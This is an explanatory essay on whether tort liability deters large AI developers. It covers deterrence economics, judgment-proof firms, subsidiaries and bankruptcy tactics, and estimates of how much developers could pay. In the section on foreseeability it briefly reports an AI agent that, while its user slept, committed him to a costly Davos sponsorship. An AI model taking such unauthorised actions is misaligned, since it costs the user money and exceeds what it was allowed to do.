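# When legal liability fails to deter large AI developers

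## How liability is meant to deter, and how it applies to AI developers

Liability law makes people and companies pay for some of the harm they do to others. Much of it is tort law, which lets people sue for money over civil wrongs other than breach of contract. Someone hurt by a careless driver, a surgeon's mistake or a faulty heater will usually have a tort claim. The payment compensates the victim and gives anyone who might cause similar harm a reason to take more care or do less of whatever is dangerous. Lawyers and economists call this second effect deterrence.

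Large AI developers, the companies that train and sell the most capable general AI models (such as Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic), face tort law like any other business. The United States still has few statutes written specifically for AI safety, so deterrence depends heavily on the threat of lawsuits. That threat only works on a company that expects to pay for the harm it causes, and large AI developers may not. They could cause more harm than they could ever pay for, many of their smaller harms will never reach a court, and they can outspend nearly anyone who sues them.

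Courts award several kinds of damages. Compensatory damages cover the victim's losses, such as medical bills, lost wages and pain. Punitive damages are added to compensation to punish bad conduct and discourage more of it. Statutory damages are an amount per violation that a statute sets in advance, and a winning plaintiff collects them without proving actual loss.

Under negligence, the usual liability rule, a company pays only for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care. Strict liability makes a company pay for harm it caused no matter how careful it was. American courts apply strict liability mainly to especially dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, and to some defective products.

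### The basic model

The economic theory of deterrence took shape in the 1970s, and Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, has done much to develop it. His *Liability for Accidents* (2005) models a company that spends an amount x on care. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, but each extra dollar reduces it by less than the one before. An accident does harm h to other people, and the company then pays damages D. The best level of care for society as a whole minimises x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm. The company minimises its own expected costs, x + p(x)D. If D equals h and the company is certain to have to pay it after an accident, the two sums are identical, so a company that considers only its own costs chooses the best level of care.

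The second term, p(x)D, is the company's expected liability, which is the payment multiplied by the chance of having to make it. A 10 percent chance of owing $100,000 is an expected liability of $10,000.

The table uses an example from Shavell's *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2002), in which an accident would cost its victim 100. The last column extends the example to show the company's own costs if it expects to pay only 50.

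| Care | Cost of care | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Company's cost if it expects to pay 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15% | 15 | 15 | 7.5 |
| Moderate | 3 | 10% | 10 | 13 | 8 |
| High | 6 | 8% | 8 | 14 | 10 |

Moderate care is best for society. It costs 3 more than no care and prevents 5 of expected harm, while high care costs another 3 and prevents only 2 more. A company that expects to pay the full 100 also chooses moderate care. If it expects to pay less than 60, it takes no care, even though it may still expect to pay more than half of the harm. If it expects to pay more than 150, it chooses high care, even though the extra care costs more than the harm it prevents.

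Negligence deters better than strict liability when a company will pay less than the harm it causes. Suppose the court sets reasonable care at the moderate level. A company that meets the standard spends 3 and owes nothing, while a company that ignores it faces an expected bill of 7.5 even if it will pay only 50 for each accident. The company stays careful until the payment it expects to make per accident falls below 20. But negligence requires the court to know much more. Under strict liability, as Shavell points out, the court needs only to measure the harm. Under negligence it must also work out the right level of care and observe the actual level, so the standard leaves out any precaution the court cannot observe, such as Shavell's example of how often a driver checks the mirror. For an AI developer, the equivalent might be how hard its staff looked for dangerous behaviour before a release.

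Negligence law also fails to stop a careful company from doing too much of a risky activity. In the example, each round of the activity costs society 13 but costs the careful company only 3, because the victims bear the remaining 10. An AI developer's activity level is roughly how widely it sells its models and for what uses. Strict liability would give a developer that met every reasonable standard of care a reason to hold back, but negligence law would not, however much harm remained.

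### What has to happen before a company pays

The model folds a long chain of events into the letter D. For the threat of liability to produce the right level of care, the following all have to hold:

1. Somebody notices the harm and connects it with the company.
2. A person with the right to sue does so.
3. That person proves that the company caused the harm and, under negligence, that it was careless.
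4. The damages match the harm.
5. The company has enough money to pay them.
6. The people inside the company who decide how much care to take respond to the cost.

The first three are probabilities, and medicine gives an idea of how small their product can be. *Does Tort Deter?* (van Rooij and Brownlee, 2021) cites research showing that only 2 to 3 percent of patients injured through negligence file a claim, and that about half of those who do receive money. So perhaps 1 to 1.5 percent of negligent injuries end in a payment. If a hospital considered only its legal costs, awards would have to be 65 to 100 times the harm for its expected liability to equal the harm it caused. A patient at least knows who operated on her, whereas a fraud victim may never learn that the fraudster used a model.

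The last condition is that the people making decisions within a company have a personal reason to prevent harm. Schwartz (1994), in *Reality in the Economic Analysis of Tort Law*, interviewed the risk manager of a large supermarket chain that charged the cost of each customer's fall to the store where it happened. Store managers' bonuses depended on their store's profit, so they had a personal reason to keep the floors dry. A company that pays every settlement out of a central legal budget gives the team deciding on a product release no such reason.

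### The claims AI developers face

American law has no general claim for harm caused by AI. People who sue AI developers use older claims, and who can sue depends on the claim.

| Claim | Typical complaint against an AI developer | Who can bring it |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Careless design, testing or release of a model | The injured person, or the estate and close family after a death |
| Product liability | A defective design or a missing warning | The injured person, whether or not they bought the product |
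| Copyright | Copying protected works to train a model | The owner of the copyright, or of an exclusive right under it |
| Privacy | Collecting or disclosing personal data unlawfully | Varies by statute: individuals can sue under Illinois's biometric law, while California leaves most of its general privacy law to public agencies |
| Consumer protection | Unfair or deceptive business practices | The Federal Trade Commission under federal law; state attorneys general and, in most states, consumers under state law |

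Several of these kinds of liability have gaps that matter for AI. Negligence law mainly protects against bodily injury and property damage, so a stranger who has only lost money usually has no claim. Product liability covers only products, and it is not always clear whether software is one. The European Union's revised product liability directive of 2024 counts software, including AI, as a product. In the United States, courts are deciding the question case by case, for instance in the suits against the companion-chatbot company Character.AI over harm to young users.

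A negligence plaintiff must also show that the harm was a foreseeable result of the carelessness. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) argues that language models make this hard to show, because no developer can predict which particular false statement or sequence of actions a model will produce. Other scholars reply that courts can ask whether the general kind of failure was foreseeable, and that it is, even if the particular failure was not. Yao accepts that this establishes a duty of care, but thinks it leaves the harder problem of how to divide the blame between developer and user.

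Yao cites March 2026 press reports about a man who asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000), and he ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros. California's AB 316 bars developers from arguing, as a complete defence, that the system acted autonomously, but it does not settle how much of the loss should fall on the man who gave the instruction. He probably would not hire a lawyer to find out, given how little he lost.

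### Whether liability changes what companies do

Researchers have spent decades testing the model's predictions about behaviour. Schwartz distinguished a strong version, in which people and companies respond to liability exactly as the equations imply, from a moderate version, in which they respond to a meaningful degree but well short of that. He rejected the strong version because negligence is so common. For example, A.H. Robins sold the Dalkon Shield contraceptive and eventually paid $2.3 billion to the women it injured, and Eli Lilly promoted an arthritis drug although it knew of deaths overseas. If the strong version were right, courts would hardly ever see such cases, because reasonable care would always have been cheaper.

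The evidence Schwartz collected for the moderate version is uneven. The Conference Board, a business research group, surveyed risk managers at 232 large corporations in the late 1980s. About 32 percent said product liability had led their company to make a design safer, and 22 percent said it had changed manufacturing or operating procedures. Self-reports like these are weak evidence. Researchers who interviewed nine manufacturers, for example, described liability in their summary as a powerful influence on design, but their detailed findings supported this for only one company. The statistical studies are more persuasive. After Quebec replaced lawsuits over car injuries with guaranteed compensation, two research teams estimated that fatal accidents rose, one by 7 percent and the other by about 10 percent, though one team attributed the increase to changes in insurance pricing made at the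 same time. An analysis of New York hospitals estimated that malpractice liability reduced negligent injuries by about 30 percent.

Later reviews are less encouraging. Van Rooij and Brownlee combined existing reviews of seven fields, from medical malpractice to environmental damage, and found the evidence inconclusive in six. The exception was the liability of company directors to their shareholders. Directors insured against shareholder suits took more risks, for example by overpaying for acquisitions, though directors who already plan to take risks may buy more insurance. Among the inconclusive fields, six studies of no-fault car insurance, which removes much of a driver's liability, found more deaths and five found no effect. For product liability, the field closest to AI, the only review available to them dated from 1992 and covered two studies. They conclude that nobody knows whether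 liability deters, not that it fails to. *The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) has since found evidence of deterrence. After five states capped damages for pain and suffering in the early 2000s, preventable injuries in their hospitals rose compared with those in states that had not.

Most of this research concerns doctors and drivers. Research on large companies is thinner, but it points more clearly to a response. *The Spillover Effects of Environmental Lawsuits on Industry Peers* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examined how 87 pollution suits against leading American firms affected competitors that had not been sued. Over the next three years, the competitors cut their toxic releases by 16.9 percent relative to firms in neighbouring lines of business. Their return on assets fell by 1.5 percentage points, so the clean-up cost them money. The sample contains only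 suits after which the defendant's shares dropped sharply, so it shows little about the effect of ordinary lawsuits. The 2024 version of the paper also found that the competitors' carbon emissions, which none of the suits had been about, went up. The companies seem to have reduced the harm they could be sued for while increasing another.

Liability can also make a company leave a market. In 1990 Vitek, the leading American maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt after its implants failed, and patients sued DuPont, the far richer company that had supplied the polymer. Suppliers of polymers and silicone then began to withdraw from medical implants of every kind. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995, leaving out jaw and breast implants, where the failures occurred.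 After 1990 implant patenting fell by 36 percent relative to patenting for other devices. The suppliers' own research did not decline, since implants were a minor market for them. Congress exempted them from most of this liability in 1998, and implant patenting recovered gradually four to five years later.

Galasso and Luo say the same thing could happen in AI, and the parallel is close. A large AI developer sells a general-purpose input to many small companies, some of which would go bankrupt after a serious accident and leave the developer as the only defendant worth suing. The developer might make its model safer, but it might also refuse customers in medicine or other risky fields if they bring in little of its revenue. It is unclear whether such refusals would be a net loss. Galasso and Luo value the missing implants at $4.1 billion a year or more, but did not subtract the injuries those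 implants would have caused.

Liability looks more effective as a deterrent when the defendant makes the product. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading medical device firms from 1995 to 2020. During a major lawsuit, which lasted about seven years on average, the firms sued were about 40 percent less likely to submit a new device of the type at issue for approval. Submissions recovered soon after the case ended, other product lines were unaffected, and devices introduced during and after the litigation were safer than earlier ones.

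Shavell himself has made a serious case against relying on product liability. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2009) concludes that its costs appear to exceed its benefits, partly because companies that injure their customers lose sales anyway and often face safety regulation. Liability can also make users careless. A 1994 statute freed makers of small aircraft from liability once a plane was 18 years old, and *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) uses this cut-off to study how owners and pilots reacted. The probability of an accident fell by about 13.6 percent, according to Tabarrok's summary in Marginal Revolution, *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013). The planes were decades old and out of their makers' control, so the result reflects how careful users were, and doesn't show whether liability leads makers to design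 better aircraft.

The market argument is weaker for AI than for toasters because it depends on the victim being a customer. A company whose network was broken into with a model's help, or an illustrator whose work went into the training data, has no purchases to withhold. The moderate version of the deterrence claim seems to fit large AI developers best. They will probably respond to liability that is large and likely, but they may do so by leaving a market or shifting to a kind of harm that nobody sues over.

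### Unable to pay, or unlikely to have to

An AI developer can expect to pay less than the harm it causes for two reasons. It may be judgment-proof, meaning it could not pay in full the damages a court could award. Or it may be able to pay but expect that most victims will not sue, will lose, or will settle for little.

In the worked example, limited assets and a chance of escaping payment have the same effect. A company with assets of 50 and a richer company with a 50 percent chance of escaping payment both expect to pay 50 for a harm of 100, and under strict liability both take no care. They respond differently to changes in the law. If courts double the damages to 200, the richer company expects to pay 100 and returns to moderate care, but the poorer one still has only 50 to lose and still takes no care. The poorer company would respond to a requirement to hold insurance, provided the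 insurer charged careless companies more. The richer one would also respond to any change that led more of its victims to sue. A single developer may need both kinds of remedy, since it could easily afford to compensate every user whom its chatbot misled about a refund but could not come close to paying for an epidemic that its model had helped someone to start.

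## When the harm is larger than the company's assets

A judgment-proof company has only its assets to lose, so any harm beyond them does not affect how careful it chooses to be. Summers (1983), in *The Case of the Disappearing Defendant*, modelled the effect on care, and Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, added insurance and the choice of whether to engage in a risky activity.

### A worked example

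Suppose a company's business carries a 1 percent chance each year of an accident that would do $10 billion of harm. A precaution costing $30 million a year would cut the chance to 0.5 percent. It would prevent $50 million of expected harm a year, so it is worth taking.

Under strict liability, a company with less than $10 billion in assets loses all of them if the accident happens. Its expected annual loss is 1 percent of its assets without the precaution, and 0.5 percent plus the $30 million cost of the precaution with it. The precaution therefore saves the company money only if its assets exceed $6 billion, because 0.5 percent of $6 billion is $30 million.

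Under negligence, a company that takes the precaution has met the standard of reasonable care and owes nothing after an accident. It therefore compares the precaution's $30 million cost with the full 1 percent of its assets, and takes the precaution if its assets exceed $3 billion.

| Company's assets | Yearly cost without the precaution | Yearly cost with it, strict liability | Yearly cost with it, negligence | Takes the precaution? |
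|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | $20 million | $40 million | $30 million | Under neither rule |
| $4 billion | $40 million | $50 million | $30 million | Only under negligence |
| $8 billion | $80 million | $70 million | $30 million | Under both rules |

The thresholds differ because the $30 million precaution halves the company's risk of ruin under strict liability but removes it under negligence. The gap is wider for precautions that reduce the risk of an accident only slightly. An $8 million measure that cut the chance of the accident from 1 percent to 0.9 percent would also be worth taking, since it would prevent $10 million of expected harm. But a company would have a financial reason to take it only if its assets exceeded $8 billion under strict liability, or $800 million under negligence.

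These figures are for an accident of one fixed size. If accidents vary in size, a company with $4 billion in assets bears the full cost of every accident below $4 billion and has the usual reasons to prevent those. Its limited assets mainly weaken its reasons to guard against rare catastrophes.

### When the advantage of negligence disappears

Shavell assumed that a careless company pays for every accident it has. *Disappearing Defendants versus Judgment-Proof Injurers* (Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, 2008) points out that courts also ask whether the carelessness caused the accident. In the example, half of a careless company's accidents would have happened even with the precaution. If courts excuse the company from paying for those, carelessness adds only 0.5 percent of its assets to its expected bill, and the threshold rises back to $6 billion. The result is the same for a rich company that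 expects to escape some lawsuits.

Courts can rarely tell which accidents more care would have prevented. Under the usual American standard, a plaintiff must show that carelessness was more likely than not the cause. If nobody could tell the avoidable accidents from the others, the probability that carelessness caused any given accident in this example would be exactly 50%, which is not enough. A court that applied the standard strictly would never hold the careless company liable. So negligence keeps its advantage only if courts are fairly generous to plaintiffs about causation. In theory, that advantage is largest for small safety improvements, whose effect is hardest to prove.

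When a precaution reduces the harm from an accident rather than its probability, a company with too few assets has no reason to take it at all. Suppose an AI developer could spend $30 million a year on containment, perhaps by making sure it can quickly cut off access to a dangerous model. This would leave the annual chance of an accident at 1 percent but reduce the harm from $10 billion to $6 billion. Containment would prevent $40 million of expected harm a year, but a company with less than $6 billion would lose everything in an accident either way. Even a company with $8 billion would have expected costs of $90 million a year with containment, including the $30 million, and $80 million without it. Under strict liability, only a company with more than $9 billion would choose containment. *Judgment Proofness under Four Different Precaution Technologies* (Dari Mattiacci and de Geest, 2003)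 shows that with precautions of this kind, companies take either the right amount of care or none, instead of gradually spending less as their assets shrink.

Limited assets can also make a company too careful, as *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers* (Miceli and Segerson, 2002) shows. Victims can't collect money the company has already spent on safety, so in effect they pay part of the cost. This subsidy is trivial for rare catastrophes, because for each dollar spent on safety it equals the chance of an accident. In the worked example, it lowers the strict liability threshold from $6 billion to $5.97 billion.

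### How much of the risky activity takes place

Even with the $30 million precaution, $50 million of expected harm remains, so the activity costs society $80 million a year. It is worth doing only if it earns at least that much before these costs. Strict liability gives a company with more than $10 billion the right incentive, because the company will go ahead only if the activity earns more than $80 million. Under negligence, the same company will go ahead if the activity earns more than $30 million.

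Neither rule works well for a company with $4 billion in assets. Under strict liability, the company skips the precaution and goes ahead if the activity earns more than $40 million. Under negligence, it takes the precaution and goes ahead if the activity earns more than $30 million. Negligence is $20 million a year better for society when the company would go ahead under either rule, but it also allows activities earning between $30 million and $40 million that strict liability would have prevented. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of harm because the utility has only $100 million to lose.

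Such a company has little reason to insure voluntarily. In the worked example, a fair premium for full cover would be $50 million a year if the company took the precaution, bringing the total cost of both to $80 million. With neither, the $4 billion company would pay $40 million a year on average. This is one reason some laws make cover compulsory.

### Borrowing ahead of the victims

This section has so far treated a company's assets as fixed, but owners can arrange for the company to have less for victims to collect. *Strategic Judgment Proofing* (Che and Spier, 2005) begins with New York taxis. Accidents involving taxis and livery cars rose by 41 percent in the 1990s, and many victims who won in court could not collect. One man, left permanently disabled by an accident in 1992, won $3.2 million from a jury and settled for $132,000. A taxi owner's main asset was the medallion, a licence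 to operate a cab, then worth about $275,000. Owners borrowed heavily against their medallions, and under American bankruptcy law a lender with collateral collects before an accident victim does. Owners of large fleets also divided them among companies that held two or three medallions each.

In Che and Spier's simple example, an owner needs $300 to buy a medallion and will earn $200 by using it. There is a 10 percent chance of an accident that does $1,000 of harm. The last row of the table shows the extreme case of their argument, in which the owner borrows against everything and immediately takes the spare cash out of the business.

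| How the owner borrows | Victim collects after an accident | Owner's expected gain | Victim's expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300, ranking behind the victim | $500 | $150 | $50 |
| $300, secured on the medallion | $200 | $180 | $20 |
| $500, secured on everything, with $200 paid out to the owner | $0 | $200 | $0 |

Every dollar the owner gains comes from the victim. However, the secured loan of $300 gives the owner more reason to drive carefully than the unsecured loan. A lender who ranks behind the victim has to charge about 11 percent interest to cover the risk, which leaves the owner with only $167 to lose in an accident, compared with $200 under the secured loan. The danger comes from borrowing more than the business needs, because an owner who has already taken out the full $200 has nothing left to lose.

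Che and Spier therefore propose letting secured lenders rank ahead of victims only up to a set limit. Putting victims first would stop the excess borrowing, but also raise interest rates and weaken the owner's reasons to take care. They also note that borrowing reduces what victims can collect only if the money leaves the company, for example as dividends or higher salaries. A company that borrows $1 billion and keeps it in the bank has as much for victims to collect as before.

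### Moving the danger into a subsidiary

A parent company does not normally have to pay its subsidiary's debts. Courts make exceptions, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil, for abuses such as fraud. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, argue that this protection gives large companies an incentive to hand dangerous work to small, separate ones. The incentive is strongest for hazards such as toxic chemicals, which can cause disease decades after exposure, because the small company may have closed before anyone sues. Ringleb and Wiggins link the expansion of liability in the early 1970s to new small corporations in risky industries, whose number they estimate grew by 20 percent between 1967 and 1980.

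Other evidence is mixed. Che and Spier cite research by Brooks on oil shipping, where heavier liability for spills led oil companies to do more of the shipping themselves, perhaps because they wanted closer control over safety. Alberini and Austin (2002), in *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, compared American states with and without strict liability for toxic pollution. They found that strict liability made releases rarer and less severe overall. They also found that small firms may have specialised in the riskier processes, though the number of small firms did not necessarily grow. That number is a weak test of whether firms are set up to escape their debts, because higher liability can also change prices and make room for new firms that have no such plan.

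A Supreme Court ruling provides a better test. Superfund, the American law on cleaning up toxic sites, makes the sites' owners and operators pay. Federal appeals courts in some regions had held a parent company liable as an operator if it controlled its subsidiary, or merely could have done so. Courts elsewhere required grounds for piercing the corporate veil. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court rejected the broader standards. A parent now had to pay for an insolvent subsidiary's site only if there were grounds for piercing the veil or the parent had run the facility itself. The ruling immediately gave parents in the first group of regions more protection and changed little for parents elsewhere.

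Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used this difference to measure how liability protection affects pollution. Their data cover plants belonging to 6,953 parent companies from 1994 to 2003. They compared changes at plants in the affected regions with changes at plants elsewhere, including plants with the same parent and plants using the same chemicals. In the five years after the ruling, the newly protected parents' plants released 5 to 9 percent more toxic waste into the ground than the comparison plants. For plants with publicly traded parents, the increase was about 17 percent.

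The companies appear to have spent less on preventing pollution. Plants in the affected regions became 15 to 17 percent less likely to change their production process in ways that cut pollution, such as modifying equipment, while output and employment did not measurably change. The extra pollution came mostly from subsidiaries in weaker financial health, whose debts a parent might otherwise have had to pay. Pollution did not increase at plants with no parent company, so a regional change in the economy or in public attitudes is unlikely to explain the result. Akey and Appel also found that the subsidiaries' chance of a high-risk credit score rose by about one percentage point, from an average of 4.3 percent, possibly because parents left less money in them.

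The plants reported their own emissions, but a government audit found the figures in this database accurate to within 3 percent for most industries. The ruling changed only one test in one statute, and separate federal rules on waste disposal still applied to every working plant. This may explain why emissions rose by only 5 to 9 percent, when the theory predicts no care at all from the poorest companies. The increase is some of the best evidence that large companies take less care when the law limits what they can lose.

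A large AI developer could get similar protection by setting up a separate company to sell its models for dangerous uses, or by leaving those uses to small customers. But a victim could still sue the developer for its own carelessness in building the model, just as parent companies remained liable under Bestfoods for facilities they ran themselves.

### Bankruptcy as a way to limit mass claims

Bankruptcy often leaves victims and governments with little. According to Akey and Appel, the Environmental Protection Agency claimed $4.8 billion from Lyondell Chemical, $3.6 billion from Asarco and $2.1 billion from Chemtura under the Superfund law. All three companies filed for bankruptcy, and the agency recovered a fraction of each claim.

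Companies that can pay their debts have also tried to use bankruptcy to limit liability. Johnson & Johnson faced tens of thousands of claims that its talcum powder had caused cancer. In 2021 it used a Texas law that lets a company split in two and choose which half takes the debts. It put the talc claims into a new subsidiary, LTL Management, which filed for bankruptcy within days. That normally halts lawsuits. Lawyers call the manoeuvre the Texas two-step. A federal appeals court threw the case out in January 2023 because Johnson & Johnson had promised LTL about $61.5 billion in funding, so LTL was not in financial distress. A second filing failed the same year. In 2025 a judge in Texas rejected a third attempt, a $9 billion plan proposed through another subsidiary, Red River Talc, and Johnson & Johnson chose not to appeal.

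In July 2026 Johnson & Johnson agreed to pay $5.5 billion outside bankruptcy to settle the remaining ovarian cancer suits (Chapman 2026, *Johnson & Johnson proposes $5.5 billion talc settlement*). The deal depends on at least 95 percent of the remaining claimants joining, and the final amount may be higher (Knauth 2026, *J&J reaches sweeping talc deal that could end decade of litigation*). Losing in the bankruptcy courts doesn't seem to have cost the company much. A week before the deal, a federal judge had told the plaintiffs to show why their claims should survive, since their witnesses could not link the powder directly to their cancers. That order probably lowered the price more than anything in bankruptcy law did. Some claims over mesothelioma, a different cancer, are still reaching juries, and a Massachusetts jury awarded $1.9 million in November 2026 (Law360, *J&J Hit With $1.9M Verdict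 Over Talc User's Cancer*).

Members of the Sackler family, who owned Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid painkiller OxyContin, did what the taxi owners had done, but on a far larger scale. They took about $11 billion, roughly three quarters of Purdue's assets, out of the company in the decade or so before it filed for bankruptcy in 2019. They then offered to return up to $6 billion in exchange for protection from opioid lawsuits, including suits by people who had never agreed to the deal. The Supreme Court rejected the plan in 2024, holding that a bankruptcy court cannot release people who are not themselves bankrupt from claims unless the claimants consent.

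A replacement settlement of $7.4 billion, most of it from the Sackler family, is now in force. In late October 2026, bankruptcy judge Sean Lane refused to stop the sale of Richard Sackler's Connecticut mansion, and the proceeds will go towards the settlement (Colliander 2026, *Sacklers lyxvilla ska säljas*). Law360's *Purdue, Ch. 15 Top Of Judges' Minds At ABI Event* reported that bankruptcy judges are still working out how far the 2024 ruling reaches.

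American courts have blocked some of the boldest uses of bankruptcy, by owners seeking protection from lawsuits without the victims' consent and by subsidiaries that can draw on a rich parent's money. A company that cannot pay can still file for bankruptcy, and its shareholders can usually keep any dividends they received while it was healthy.

### What the model leaves out

In Shavell's model, a company can lose only the assets that victims could collect, but real owners can lose more. Suppose an accident would also drive away customers and staff, destroying $3 billion of future profits for the $4 billion company in the worked example. Victims could not collect that $3 billion, but the owners would still lose it. With $7 billion at stake, they would take the precaution even under strict liability. A company with valuable prospects is therefore likely to be more careful than its assets alone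 would make it.

A company close to failure has few future profits to protect. Akey and Appel found that the increase in pollution after Bestfoods came mainly from plants whose parent companies were near financial distress or already had environmental debts. They suggest these parents may have cut prevention spending to free up cash for more urgent needs.

Concern for reputation does not reliably keep a company from causing harm. In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales used internal documents that came out in trials to study the chemical company DuPont, one of the most respected companies in America. Its pollution eventually cost it around a billion dollars. They conclude that polluting was still a rational choice for the company, given how likely it was to be caught, even if prevention would have cost less than the damage to people's health. DuPont could afford to pay for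 the harm, so liability failed to deter it because the pollution was hard to detect. A $10 billion accident would be much harder to hide than a slow leak of chemicals, so reputation may do more to prevent it.

A chief executive whose company causes a disaster will probably lose her job and much of her wealth, which may make her more cautious than the shareholders would like. Share options instead encourage risk-taking, because their value rises with the share price but cannot fall below zero. In Akey and Appel's data, the extra pollution came from companies whose executives' pay rose most with swings in the share price. Shavell lists criminal penalties among the remedies for the judgment-proof problem, because a manager can go to prison however little the company owns, but he notes that imposing them is costly for society.

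## How much harm large AI developers could pay for

How far the judgment-proof problem affects AI depends on how much developers could pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines the developers one at a time. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI insurance, so he has a stake in the answer, although his conclusion weakens one of the usual arguments for such insurance.

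### A sudden bill for $20 billion

Trout asked whether each developer would go bankrupt if a court held it liable for about $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. The largest single policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, run to a few billion dollars, and some companies hold several. Trout did not try to estimate how much harm AI might do.

Using figures from mid-2025, Trout found that Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could all pay, since each had net assets and yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions. Small laboratories such as Imbue, Cohere and Mistral, with yearly revenues ranging from less than $10 million to about $100 million, could not pay. They also own little that a court could sell, because most of their value lies in algorithms, reputation and staff. In California, staff can leave for a competitor because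 the state does not enforce non-compete clauses.

OpenAI and Anthropic fell in between. Neither was likely to have $20 billion in cash, so each would have had to raise it from investors just after a disaster. The investors might have put in more money, or they might have seized any collateral they held and sold their shares. Trout thought a rush to sell could quickly force OpenAI into bankruptcy.

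He considered Elon Musk's company xAI better able to pay for harm than its small revenue suggested, because it controlled a supercomputer and had the backing of the world's richest man. The supercomputer's 200,000 chips were worth about $4 billion, though xAI may not have owned them. The second reason is weak because shareholders do not owe a company's debts. Musk could have chosen to rescue xAI, but victims could not have forced him to. Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, has since taken over xAI.

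### The same test in late 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have both grown enormously since Trout collected his figures.

| | Anthropic in Trout's test | Anthropic, late 2026 | OpenAI in Trout's test | OpenAI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | About $2 billion a year | $17 billion in one quarter | $3.7 billion in 2024 | $10 billion in one quarter |
| Profit or loss | Unprofitable | Operating loss of $0.6 billion in the quarter | Loss of about $5 billion in 2024 | Operating loss of about $13.5 billion in the quarter, including stock-based pay |
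| Value of the company | $60 billion | $1.4 trillion | $300 billion | $1.25 trillion, the price it is asking of investors |
| $20 billion as a share of that value | 33% | 1.4% | 6.7% | 1.6% |

Anthropic could now easily pay a $20 billion judgment. On 30 September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, which covers the company's securities filing. It went public in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, as Oreskovic (2026) reported in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*. Anthropic (2026) put its own proceeds at about $91.6 billion before fees, plus $26 billion from a private sale of shares to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The judgment would take about 8 percent of the combined total. The filing also shows a net loss of $23.3 billion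 for the quarter, but most of that was a non-cash accounting charge on convertible notes.

Anthropic's weak point is its spending commitments, which the filing lists at $895.4 billion, mostly for computing. That equals about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports another $150 billion to $175 billion of expected computing payments not included in that total. If revenue keeps growing quickly, the company may meet its commitments without trouble. But a serious accident could drive customers away and leave the commitments in place, and the company would then need the same cash to pay both its suppliers and its victims.

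OpenAI's finances are still uncertain. It took in $13 billion in 2025 (TechSpot, *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, 2026) and expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year and $40 billion next year (Dina, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'*, 2026). A $20 billion judgment would equal a little over five months of cash burn at this year's rate.

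OpenAI is now struggling to raise $20 billion. It set out in September to raise $30 billion but lowered the target when too few investors came forward, according to *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026). It has secured about $11 billion so far, according to Financial Times reporting cited in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026). Investors complain that its finances are opaque, and it has no credit rating from the main agencies, which makes borrowing expensive. A company worth $1.25 trillion could in theory raise $20 billion by selling 1.6 percent of itself, but investors who hesitate to fund OpenAI's growth would probably be even less willing to fund compensation for its victims.

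Either company could pay more if the payments were spread over years, as courts and settlements often allow. BP survived a bill of more than $60 billion for the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, partly by selling assets and paying in instalments. But BP made large profits in most years and owned oilfields that other companies wanted to buy.

### Where injured people rank among creditors

If a developer did go bankrupt, some other creditors would collect before the people it had injured. Under American law, lenders with collateral come first, up to the collateral's value, as victims of New York's taxis found. The costs of the bankruptcy come next, followed by a short list of priority claims, including some unpaid wages and taxes. Injured people share what is left with suppliers, bondholders and other ordinary creditors, normally in proportion to what each is owed. In a liquidation, punitive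 damages rank behind all the ordinary claims. Shareholders come last.

This order will matter more as developers borrow. Dina reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both plan to fund their growth partly through debt, and they could offer chips or data centres as collateral. Trout found it unclear how much security OpenAI's backers already hold.

Long-term contracts would also reduce victims' share. Most of Anthropic's commitments are not yet debts, because suppliers have not yet delivered what the company agreed to buy. A bankrupt company can abandon such contracts, but the suppliers can then claim for their losses, and those claims rank equally with the victims'. If victims are owed $100 billion and $100 billion remains after the secured lenders have collected, the victims recover everything when there are no other creditors. If suppliers claim another $300 billion, the victims recover only $25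 billion.

Suppliers' claims would be far smaller than the commitments, because suppliers must subtract what they can earn by selling the computing capacity to someone else. However, they might find few buyers after an AI disaster.

Where victims rank among a bankrupt company's creditors affects compensation more than deterrence, because shareholders usually lose everything no matter who collects what remains. Anthropic's shareholders have about $1.4 trillion at stake, far more than victims could collect, which gives them a reason to prevent accidents that cause much more than $20 billion in harm.

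### Harms that no company could pay for

Some accidents could cost far more than $20 billion. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) gives two benchmarks: Hurricane Katrina, which did an estimated $125 billion of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. An attack on power grids planned with a model's help might do nearly as much damage as Katrina, and an epidemic started with a model's help might cost nearly as much as the pandemic.

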